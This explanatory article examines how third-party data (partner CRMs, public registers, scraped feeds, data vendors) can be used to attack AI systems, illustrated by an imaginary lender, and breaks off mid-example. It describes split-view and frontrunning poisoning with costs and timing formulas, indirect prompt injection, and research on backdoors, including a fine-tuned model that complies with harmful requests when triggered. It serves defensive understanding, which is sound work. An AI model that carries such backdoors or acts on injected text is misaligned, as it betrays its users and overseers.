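# Third-party data as an attack surface for AI systems: partner CRMs, public records and scraped feeds

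## What is third-party data, and how does it reach an AI system?

Third-party data is data that an organisation uses but another party collected, holds or edits. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on it at every stage. Developers train models on web pages, companies buy datasets from specialist firms, and a bank's software looks up a customer in a government register before it scores a loan. The data supply chain is the sequence of people and systems that a record passes through from whoever first wrote it to the AI system that uses it.

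The chain matters for security because most of a modern AI system's rules come from its model, which learns them from data instead of having developers write them by hand. The model is the part of the system that turns an input into a prediction or a text. Six government security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (NSA, CISA, FBI, ASD's ACSC, NCSC-NZ and NCSC-UK, 2025) say in joint guidance that an attacker who can manipulate the data can also manipulate the system's logic. The attacker may never touch the system itself. The data's sources are therefore part of the system's attack surface, the set of points at which an outsider can affect it.

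Many organisations cannot see their whole AI supply chain. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a white paper from the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford research centre GCSCC, 78% of workshop participants reported limited or partial visibility of theirs. Only 18 people from 13 organisations answered the survey behind the paper, so the figure is at most an indication.

### Four kinds of supplier

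What an outsider can do through a source depends on who is allowed to add entries to it, who checks them and who can correct them later.

A partner CRM is a customer relationship management database run by another company, which shares or synchronises its records with partners. The partner's sales staff write to it, and so do members of the public, usually without knowing it, when they fill in a web form that creates a record. The partner checks entries as far as its own business requires, which may mean checking only that the telephone number works. A company that receives copies can correct them, but the next synchronisation may restore the error unless the partner corrects the original.

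A public record is an entry in a register or archive that a public body keeps, such as a company filing, a deed or a court document. The state has not necessarily verified the entry. At Companies House, the United Kingdom's company register, companies and their agents supply the entries, and for a long time the registrar had to accept anything "properly delivered" and had limited powers to query suspicious filings. A 2023 law gave the registrar more power, according to the UK government's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* factsheet. She can now reject a filing that appears inconsistent with information she already holds, and can demand evidence about entries already on the register, though the government expects her to use this second power "sparingly" and on the riskiest cases first. Anyone who sets up, runs, owns or controls a company must also verify their identity, according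 to Companies House.

Correcting the register takes longer. On its blog, Companies House (2024) says the recipient of a formal query has 14 days to respond, and failing to do so is a criminal offence. In its guidance on removing information, Companies House (2024) says it will remove material once it is satisfied that the material is false or misleading, or was filed without the company's authority. It asks for supporting evidence and may leave complex cases to a court. A business that only reads the register can raise a concern but then has to wait for the outcome.

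A scraped feed is a continuing stream of content that software copies automatically from websites. Anyone who can edit one of those sites can add content to the feed, and most of the public can edit a crowd-sourced site such as Wikipedia. Volunteers check Wikipedia edits, but often after they have appeared. The NSA and its partners note that pages developers gather by crawling the web at large have no trusted curator to detect malicious edits. A site's owner can correct a page at any time, but the correction doesn't change copies that others have already taken.

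A data vendor is a company that AI developers pay to collect, label or write data. The vendor may use its own employees, contractors, or crowdworkers whom the buyer never meets. It checks their work, and the buyer may check a sample. Plexal and GCSCC warn that such outsourcing can obscure the source and quality of the data, and that errors become difficult to trace once a developer has used the data to build a model. The vendor can issue a corrected file, but this does not correct a model already trained on the old one.

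### Four ways in which the data takes effect

During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. A bad example affects those parameters, and its effect is mixed with that of all the others. Deleting the record afterwards does not remove its effect, so the developer usually has to retrain the model without it.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, narrower dataset. The timing is a problem because, as Plexal and GCSCC point out, the model may have passed its robustness and safety checks before the fine-tuning data arrives.

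Data also reaches a model after training, while the model is in use. A predictive model takes a row of input fields, such as a company's turnover and age, and returns a number or a category. A false value in that row distorts one prediction but doesn't change the model.

A language model, which produces text in reply to text, can take in whole documents through retrieval, in which software looks up documents when someone asks a question and gives them to the model with the question. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes how developers connect language models to corporate databases in this way and also equip models to take actions such as browsing the web. A model that can take actions is called an agent. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a guide from a software security foundation, says that retrieved documents serve the same purpose as training data, because both control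 what the model does, and concludes that both need the same protection.

### One application, two systems

An imaginary lender to small companies receives applicants' details from brokers' CRMs, company details from a public register and news from a scraped feed. It retrains a risk model every month and gives its staff an AI assistant that reads the same records.

A joinery firm wants to borrow £60,000 for machinery. Its director fills in a broker's web form with the company's registration number, annual turnover, years of trading and, in a free-text box, the purpose of the loan. The form creates a record in the broker's CRM, and one of the broker's employees telephones the director and adds a note to it. That night a synchronisation job copies the record, including the note, into the lender's database. The lender's software then uses the registration number to look up the firm's directors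 and latest accounts in the public register, and attaches any articles from the news feed that mention the firm by name.

Two models then use the record. The risk model takes only the structured fields (numbers and categories) and estimates the probability that the firm will default. When a loan officer asks the assistant to summarize the application, the retrieval software passes the language model everything on file: the director's own words, the broker's note, the filing and the news. If the lender also lets the assistant request documents or change an application's status, the assistant is an agent, and text in the file can affect what it does as well as what it writes.

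Some months later, when the lender's books show whether the firm pays on time, the same record is added to the training data for the risk model's next retraining. The turnover figure that the director typed on Monday has already influenced the decision about that firm, and after retraining it also influences, very slightly, the score of every later applicant.

Data vendors reach this lender indirectly, through the company that built the assistant. That company may have fine-tuned its language model on sample loan summaries that a vendor's contractors wrote, and the lender will probably never see those summaries. The NSA and its partners caution that inaccurate data can compromise both the model trained on it and any model built on that one.

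The arrangement described so far has no step that holds new records back. ASD's ACSC (2025), the Australian government's cyber security centre, recommends that organisations quarantine outside data by keeping it on a separate, isolated system and testing it there before moving it to internal systems. This would add a delay, so the lender would have to judge how long a joinery firm is willing to wait.

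### Poisoning, backdoors and injected instructions

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering data so that a model trained on it, or a system that retrieves it, behaves as the attacker wants. NIST dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against the automatic generation of computer worm signatures, and to 2008, against spam classification. NIST uses the term only for attacks on training, while OWASP also applies it to data that a system retrieves and adds to a prompt. The wider meaning fits the lender, because one altered record can reach both systems. ASD's ACSC writes that hostile actors are already poisoning AI training data, but it does not name a victim.

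Some poisoning spoils a model's results for ordinary inputs. OWASP calls this sabotage and considers it relatively easy to detect, since ordinary tests use ordinary inputs. A backdoor is harder to find because it is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In OWASP's example, an attacker manipulates a fraud detector to ignore transactions of one specific amount. Tests on normal cases will probably miss the backdoor, and an engineer cannot find it by reading the model's parameters, which people cannot interpret.

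Backdoor attacks are also more demanding. According to NIST, they are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the data that the finished model receives, because the attacker has to plant the trigger first and present it later. At the lender, an applicant gets both kinds of control through the broker's web form, since every application is an input today and may become a training example in a few months. However, the applicant cannot write the outcome, "repaid" or "defaulted", which comes from the lender's own records. NIST uses the term "clean-label poisoning" for attacks that work under this restriction.

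Indirect prompt injection needs no training. The attacker places text in data so that a language model reading the data treats the text as an instruction. The term appears in the subtitle of *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), a paper on attacks against applications built around language models. The attack is indirect because the attacker never types anything into the assistant. The loan officer asks an innocent question, and the retrieval software gives the assistant the attacker's text along with the data it needs to answer. The free-text box on the broker's form and news articles are obvious places for such text. The text would have no effect on the risk model, which never receives it, but a false turnover figure can mislead both the risk model and the assistant.

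Innocent changes in data can look like attacks. Data drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, compared with the data it learned from. As a rule of thumb, the NSA and its partners say that slow change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. But their first example of drift is an upstream change of units from miles to kilometres, which would appear abruptly. A broker that began recording turnover in thousands of pounds would cause the same false alarm, while an attacker who altered a few records a week might go unnoticed.

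### Integrity and truth

Data has integrity if it has not changed since a stated moment. NIST's glossary gives several definitions of *data integrity*. One covers only unauthorised alteration since the data was created, transmitted or stored, while another also includes accidental change and loss. In *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, Shirey (2007) limits the term to the constancy of data values, and uses "correctness integrity" for the correctness of the information and "source integrity" for the trustworthiness of its source.

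Suppose the joinery firm turns over £300,000 a year and its director types £900,000. If every later system copies the figure faithfully, the record has perfect integrity even though it is false. A digital signature would not help, since it only shows whether the data matches what was signed. Provenance, the documented origin of data and any later changes to it, would be more useful to the lender because it would show that the figure came only from the applicant, but the lender would still have to find out whether the figure is right.

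Official documents use "integrity" more loosely. When the UK government refers to the integrity of the company register, it means the quality of the information in it. The NSA and its partners quote a US intelligence community definition that first covers how far users can trust data, given its origin and history, and then covers unexpected changes. A buyer who sees "data integrity" in a supplier's brochure would benefit from asking which meaning the supplier intends.

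### Four points of entry

An attacker who wants to influence the lender through its data has four places to start.

| Point of entry | What it looks like at the lender | Does it need an intrusion? |
|---|---|---|
| A false record through the normal channel | A sham applicant fills in the broker's form, or files invented accounts at the register | No |
| Takeover of a source | Someone buys the lapsed web address of a trade magazine that the news feed still scrapes | No, if the address is for sale; yes, if the attacker has to steal a login |
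| Alteration in transit | Someone changes the turnover figure between the broker's CRM and the lender's database | Yes |
| A break-in at the supplier | An intruder edits records inside the broker's CRM or a vendor's dataset | Yes |

The sham applicant uses the form as its designers intended, so a security team that searches its logs for a break-in will find none, even though the submission may well be fraud. OWASP describes the same method in online shops, where fake accounts post positive reviews so that a system recommends certain products more often. Timing can make the method more effective. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a crowd-sourced site just before a scheduled copy is made, so that the copy includes the edit before anyone reverts it.

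A takeover works because a web address can stay the same while its owner changes. Many large datasets are lists of addresses, and users download the content later. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes the content at a listed address after the dataset's curator has viewed it but before a user downloads it. Expired addresses make this cheap. The NSA and its partners estimated that an effective attack on one dataset could cost as little as $60. The lender's news feed has a similar weakness, because the scraping software keeps visiting an address even if someone else takes it over.

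To alter data in transit, an attacker needs access to the connection between two companies or to a service that carries the data for them. Integrity checks are designed to detect this kind of change. If a broker sends one figure and a lender receives another, comparing the two exposes the change.

After a break-in at the supplier, that comparison may not reveal the false record. The record leaves the broker's CRM through the usual account and in the usual format, and if the broker signs its files, the signature is genuine. ASD's ACSC makes the general point that such checks do not cover changes made before publication. The attacker may also be an insider, such as an employee with a valid login to the broker's CRM. OWASP notes that an insider could carry out several of these attacks, and that a supplier may itself be malicious and poison the data before delivering it.

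## How can outsiders alter web data before it is collected for training?

Outsiders can contribute to much of the web, and a developer who gathers pages in bulk cannot read them all. Researchers studied data poisoning for years without establishing how an attacker's examples would get into a real training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023, revised 2024), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues described two ways, split-view poisoning and frontrunning poisoning, and estimated what each would achieve.

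### Why image datasets are lists of addresses

Models that connect pictures with words learn from hundreds of millions of captioned images. One public collection, LAION-5B, has five billion entries, and its images would fill several hundred terabytes. Because storing that much data is expensive and republishing other people's photographs raises privacy and copyright problems, the maintainers of such datasets publish only a list of captions and the web addresses of the images. Anyone who wants to train a model downloads the images from the original websites, sometimes years later.

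The images at the listed web addresses can change even if the list stays the same. Website owners rent their domain names (the part of a web address that identifies the site) by the year. When an owner stops paying, anyone else can rent the name and decide what the old addresses return. An attacker who does this doesn't have to know when developers will use the list, because every later download is affected.

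The new owner of a domain cannot edit the captions or add lines to the list, but the list is public, so an attacker can search it for expired domains whose images already have useful captions. Someone who wants a model to detect apples where there are none can look for captions containing "apple".

### What it cost to buy part of a dataset

In August 2022, Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets for expired domains and what they would cost to buy. In every dataset, more than 0.01% of the data was hosted on domains that were for sale. An attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60, which is roughly 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. The table shows five of the ten datasets.

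| Dataset | Year of release | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share for sale within $10,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.48% | at least 15 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3 | 1.04% | at least 0.11% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.06% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.15% | at least 5 |
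| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.02% | at least 7 |

Even a new dataset can be vulnerable. COYO-700M already contained expired domains on the day of its release, because its makers took nearly a year to collect it and some of the first sites had lapsed by then.

In a separate test to count downloads, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived. They counted a visitor as downloading the dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images under their control, including some from each of the six domains, and if at least half of its requests were for listed images. These criteria excluded search engines and other general crawlers (programs that follow links and copy the pages they find). Over six months, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They returned an error message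 each time, so they did not poison anything.

The researchers also checked whether anyone else had carried out the attack by searching CC-3M and LAION-400M for domains that had changed hands and now returned different images. They found one, in CC-3M, but it belonged to a domain-trading company that answered every request with an advertisement. Split-view poisoning had therefore been shown to be possible but had no known victims at that point. Its effects could still be serious. In a local copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images per target was enough to make a newly trained model misclassify six out of ten chosen pictures.

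These measurements are several years old, and some maintainers have responded. Six of the ten datasets now include a hash of each image, a digital fingerprint that lets users detect a changed file. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool, but developers who leave it off remain exposed. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes, and between 0.09% and 0.24% of their data was on expired domains. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was generally still enough to control 0.01% of a dataset.

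### Editing Wikipedia just before the copy

An outsider can get false text into training data by editing a Wikipedia article shortly before it is copied. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site, so developers normally use the scheduled copies it offers of the whole encyclopedia. For the English edition, copying starts on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random moment will probably be gone before the article is copied. But if the edit is online when the article is copied, it stays in that copy permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the site a minute later.

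To use this, an attacker has to know when the software will reach a particular article. A full copy takes nearly a day. Several programs work in parallel, each going through its own share of the articles in numerical order, at a speed that hardly varies from one copy to the next. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, publishes the starting time. The prediction is then simple:

*expected time for an article = start of this copy + (time of the article in the last copy − start of the last copy)*

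If the software reached an article nine hours after the start last time, it should do so after about nine hours this time.

Wikipedia does not publish when the software copied each article, but Carlini and colleagues showed how to estimate this from the public edit history. Suppose the last copy includes an edit made to one article at 14:05 but not an edit made to the next article at 14:40. Because the software copies the articles in order, it must have copied both between those times. The researchers' predictions were mostly within half an hour of times reconstructed this way. The reconstructed times were themselves uncertain by about half an hour, so the researchers assumed that an attacker could predict the true time to within an hour.

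The researchers then studied how long false edits last. They took 18 months of edits, from January 2021 to June 2022, and identified reversions by editors' comments, such as "rv". About 32% of the reverted edits had been online for more than an hour.

An attacker who edits too early risks a reversion before the copy, and one who edits too late misses it. For a given timing, the researchers calculated each article's chance of success as follows:

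*chance of success = (chance that nobody reverts the edit before the latest possible copying time) × (1 if the edit comes before the earliest possible copying time, otherwise 0)*

Averaged over all the articles, this came to 6.5% at the best of the timings tried. That is far below 32% because the formula assumes the worst case for the attacker wherever the copying time is uncertain.

The estimate means that someone who edited every article in the English Wikipedia once could expect about 6.5% of the false edits to end up in the copy. Someone who edited 100 articles could expect six or seven. The estimate assumes that the attacker knows the best timing in advance and that Wikipedia would not block the attacker's accounts or limit the number of edits. The researchers thought Wikipedia probably would take such steps if someone tried to edit every article.

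Other assumptions make the figure too low. An attacker could target the same article more than once. For ethical reasons, the researchers made no false edits themselves, so their timings come from edits that volunteers noticed and reverted. A small, plausible change to a date or a figure might last much longer.

Smaller editions are often easier to attack because copying them takes less time and is more predictable. Of the 35 other languages tested, 22 had a higher rate than English, and the highest was 25.3%.

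How much this matters for a model depends on how much of its training data comes from Wikipedia. Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of documents in Dolma 3, a recent public dataset for language models, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). But *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) points out that developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training because they trust it. The 2024 paper cites the 6.5% estimate but treats the effect on a trained model as a separate question, which it tests.

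Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the 2023 paper appeared. Copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back until volunteers have had time to correct it, would make the attack harder.

### Why an open crawl is harder to protect

Most of the text language models learn from comes from sources much less orderly than Wikipedia. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) reports that Common Crawl, the largest public archive of web pages, has stored hundreds of billions of pages since 2008 and releases new ones every month. Refined versions of it made up more than 80% of the training data for GPT-3 and Llama, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). One widely used version, FineWeb, contains English text from Common Crawl that has been cleaned and stripped of duplicates.

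Open web crawls lack the protections available for image lists and Wikipedia. The maintainer of an image list has seen the original pictures and can publish fingerprints of them, and Wikipedia's volunteers eventually revert bad edits. An open crawl has no curator and no trusted original to compare a page with. Ordinary web pages also change constantly, often completely, so a large change is not suspicious in itself. Carlini and colleagues suggested accepting an item only if it appears on many different websites. This would make attacks harder, but it would also discard legitimate information published on only one site.

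An attacker doesn't even need a website. Graf and colleagues studied whether comments posted under other people's articles could reach a training dataset. They took 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced existing comments with their own text in local copies of those pages and ran the copies through the tools that developers use to prepare training data. The inserted text survived the extraction of plain text from the page in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page succeeds:

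*0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%*

The filters were not reacting to the planted comments in particular. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. To reach 0.13%, though, an attacker would have to comment on every page that allows comments. The planted texts also averaged under 40 words, so they would make up a much smaller share of the words than of the pages. The figure understates how often a smaller attack would succeed, because it includes attempts on pages with no comment section, which an attacker would skip. The researchers did not post anything on real websites, and they acknowledge that spam protection could stop many comments that their method counts as possible. They tested only one set of filters.

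The researchers also trained small language models on data containing planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, their largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of test comparisons, against 52.5% for a model trained on clean data. The difference shrank to less than three percentage points after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to answer requests. This is reassuring about this kind of bias, at least in models far smaller than commercial ones.

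Propaganda from the Pravda network, a group of websites that publish pro-Russian material in many languages, is already entering the Common Crawl archive. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, reports that the network's English-language content in the archive grew from 37 articles in November 2024 to roughly 40,000 pieces a year later. DFRLab expects this to "almost certainly skew" future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It bases this prediction on the growth in numbers, which shows exposure but not yet an effect on models' answers. DFRLab also acknowledges that 40,000 pages is a tiny number beside the billions in the archive.

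### Poison Fountain and protest poisoning

Some website owners now deliberately and openly give crawlers false material. Poison Fountain, a project that became public in January 2026, runs a web service that generates text and code containing errors. Participating owners set up their sites to send this material to visitors they identify as AI crawlers.

The project's website says "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species" and that its members "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", as quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. The founders also argue that regulation is too slow, according to *‘Otrovat ćemo vam modele’*, a report from the Croatian news site 24sata. An anonymous source told the technology site The Register that the members work for major US AI companies, but no one appears to have confirmed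 this.

Most other site owners who resist crawlers have more ordinary complaints. Crawlers can slow a website down or knock it offline, and owners have to pay for the extra capacity. They also fear losing advertising and licensing income if people read an AI system's answer instead of visiting the site. Tori Noble, writing on Techdirt in June 2026, calls many of these worries understandable, although she opposes closing the web to automated access.

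One response is a tarpit, software that wastes a crawler's time with an endless series of generated pages. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a tarpit called Iocaine on their own computers. Their crawler finished an ordinary test site after 395 requests, but on the tarpit it was still finding new addresses when they stopped it at 1,500. According to Digiday's *WTF is LLM honeypotting?*, publishers and online shops have begun to try similar methods, mainly to make scraping unprofitable. Some in the industry doubt that this will work, because a determined scraper can switch to a new set of bots.

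Deliberate data poisoning is a small part of the movement against AI. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 930,000 Reddit posts and identified 3,312 actions against AI, of which 4.6% involved data poisoning. Artists' tools that alter images to make them less useful for training were far more common. Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts in its own Reddit forum.

The main objection, made by 24sata, is that a web full of poisoned data and countermeasures would hurt everyone who relies on search, summaries and automation, as well as the large AI companies. Simon Wistow, co-founder of the web delivery company Fastly, told Digiday in response to a similar objection that these methods supply nonsense with no political message, and that nonsense in an AI system's answers is a sign that its developer took content without paying.

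This is a fair defence of tarpits that produce gibberish, but a weaker one for Poison Fountain, whose output looks normal. Someone who asks an AI assistant for code and receives code with a hidden mistake cannot know where the mistake came from. The material also reaches organisations other than AI companies. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from tarpits and poisoning services in Common Crawl, which academic researchers also use.

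In the same study, researchers collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain and checked 322 by hand. They found at least one error, such as a false claim or broken logic, in 68% of those they checked and none in the rest. When they ran the code through the public filters used to prepare training data for StarCoder2, a family of language models that write computer code, 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from the hosting site GitHub. The filters mostly check the code's form, which was fine. However, that training data comes from code repositories, so someone would first have to upload the bad code to one. Only 16.4% of tarpit text passed filtering, but a trivial change in punctuation raised this to 91.9%. One tarpit page was already in FineWeb.

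None of this shows that a model trained on the material performs worse. According to Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, a Russian summary of an English-language article, large AI companies rarely comment on the subject and clean their data before training. Poison Fountain's founders claim that a relatively small amount of bad data can spoil a model. Experiments have shown that a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor, but those documents all taught the model the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's errors have no common trigger, and 98% of the responses Zhang and colleagues collected were different from one another.

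## How much altered data does it take to change a model?

A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model trained on many millions. In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment suggesting that the success of a simple backdoor depends on the number of altered documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Researchers had previously expressed the amount an attacker needs mainly as a percentage, which made large models look fairly safe because even a small percentage of a huge dataset is more text than an attacker could plausibly place.

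### The 250-document experiment

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a ratio earlier research had found efficient. That came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

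Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens that read as gibberish. A model with this backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears in its input and then produces nonsense. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during training. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can be tested only after the model has learned to refuse them.

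Their measure was perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

*perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N tokens)*

Here p is the probability that the model gave each token before seeing it. If every token has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Gibberish is hard to predict, so its perplexity is high. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

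The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 or 500 on every model size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor at a similar stage, after training on about the same number of poisoned documents.

### The same dose as a percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The share is then easy to work out:

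*poisoned share = 420,000 ÷ number of tokens in the training data*

This gives 0.0035% for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The last column of the table shows how many documents an attacker would need if the smallest model's percentage were the real requirement.

| Model's parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
|---|---|---|---|
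| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The largest model took the same number of documents to poison as the smallest, even though those documents made up a share of its training data about 22 times smaller. The 2024 paper *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* had assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model here would mean about 155,000 documents of this length.

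One likely reason is that the clean data does not contain the trigger, so no amount of it contradicts what the model learns about that string from the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents.

The number 250 is not a general threshold. In further experiments, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers have published versions from different stages of training. They tried to add a backdoor that would make the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. But it took more of them when they were placed close together. Training adjusts the parameters once for each batch of examples, so concentrating the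 poisoned examples in fewer batches may have given the model fewer chances to learn from them.

The Wikipedia attack in the previous section gives a rough idea of the effort involved. If 6.5% of false edits reach the scheduled copy, an attacker would have to make about 3,850 edits to get 250 into it. Several paragraphs of gibberish would probably disappear sooner than ordinary vandalism, so the real number would be higher.

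The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), the joint guidance quoted earlier, suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model "forgets" them. This advice is for false information, and it may well help there, but 20 times more clean text made no difference to the gibberish backdoor. Clean training after the last poisoned example did weaken the Pythia backdoor, but slowly and at a rate that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data.

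### Fine-tuning takes fewer examples

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger of three Latin-sounding words followed the request. For each poisoned example, the dataset included one in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger. The rest of the data was harmless. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

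A backdoor like this is easy to miss. One model that the researchers trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger and refused all of those that did not.

The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers. The success rate of the backdoor that switches from English to German passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

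According to formulas the researchers fitted to these results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. That double logarithm rises only from 1.9 to 2.4 as the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same data, so the pattern may not hold beyond the range they tested.

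The training settings had a larger effect than the size of the dataset. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. In datasets of 1,000 examples, the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 poisoned examples to pass 80% at the highest learning rate tested and 90 examples at the lowest. The order of the examples also mattered. When the researchers put all the poisoned examples for Llama at the start, later fine-tuning on clean data almost erased the backdoor. An outside supplier normally controls neither the learning rate nor the order.

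However, a supplier can control the examples themselves. The imaginary lender's AI assistant may have learned from loan summaries written by a vendor's contractors. A contractor who wrote ten summaries a day could supply 90 poisoned ones in nine working days. Souly and colleagues mention contractors as a possible route, but note that researchers have studied its practicality less than that of poisoning the web.

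### Does a backdoor survive later training?

The main experiment by Souly and colleagues covered only pretraining, the first, large round of training. Developers follow this with instruction and safety training, so the researchers did not show that an outsider could poison a finished commercial chatbot. Anthropic, whose staff took part, describes the result as applying to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours. Producing gibberish is a crude change, and a backdoor that made an agent misuse its tools in particular circumstances might take more examples. The researchers leave this open.

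In an appendix, the researchers tried a small imitation of safety training. They trained models with the backdoor that switches to German to answer in English, even when the question was in German. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the attack's success rate below 30%. With Pythia, the rate fell almost to zero.

This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which behaviour to remove. Developers are in a similar position with harmful requests, which safety training covers anyway. However, they would not think to train away a backdoor that makes an assistant praise loan applications for one exact amount.

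Earlier results conflict on how well backdoors survive later training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* tested models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that backdoors that make a model output gibberish survived, while those that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but it tested backdoors planted after pretraining.

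The 2026 experiment by Graf and colleagues, described in the previous section, tested a subtler change, a preference for one company over another. Instruction tuning removed most of that preference. Their models were also small, so the two studies together provide little evidence about commercial systems.

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, spent several years on finding and removing backdoors. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that complete removal is still an unsolved problem. The methods they tried can weaken a backdoor, but a developer who sees it stop working in tests has some evidence that it is gone but can't be certain. They consider large language models especially difficult, because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, and there are far too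 many possible inputs to search.

### False medical facts

Unlike a backdoor, false medical information can affect anyone who asks about the subject, and the attacker has to compete with all the correct text in the model's training data.

Alber, Yang and colleagues tested how much altered data it takes to change a model in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, January 2025). They replaced some of the text in a copy of The Pile, a public collection of training text, with medical misinformation written by a language model. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. The 2,000 articles needed for this cost about $5 to generate. The resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content than a clean one. Poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a hospital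 that chose a model by those scores would not have noticed the difference.

This test used more than twice as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues needed for a model three times the size, yet the effect was much weaker. The comparison is loose, because Souly and colleagues measured gibberish and this test measured harmful statements. Still, the result fits the idea that poisoned text has less effect when other training data contradicts it.

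Assuming that the required percentage of altered data stays constant, Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on a model trained on two trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. If false facts behave like backdoors, the true number would be much lower. Their study was not designed to separate the effect of the number of altered articles from the effect of their percentage, so it cannot show whether this is the case. The difference hardly matters to an attacker at these prices, though placing 40,000 articles where a developer will collect them is much harder than generating them.

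### Loan and fraud models

A loan-scoring model is usually trained on thousands of records, far fewer than the number of documents used to train a language model, and one partner may supply a large share of those records. The percentage of altered records can therefore matter a great deal for this kind of system.

Suppose the lender estimates the risk of lending to joinery firms simply by averaging past results. It has 1,000 such loans on its books, of which 100 defaulted, so the estimate is 10%. A dishonest broker now adds invented loans, all of them marked as repaid:

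*estimated default rate = real defaults ÷ (real loans + invented loans)*

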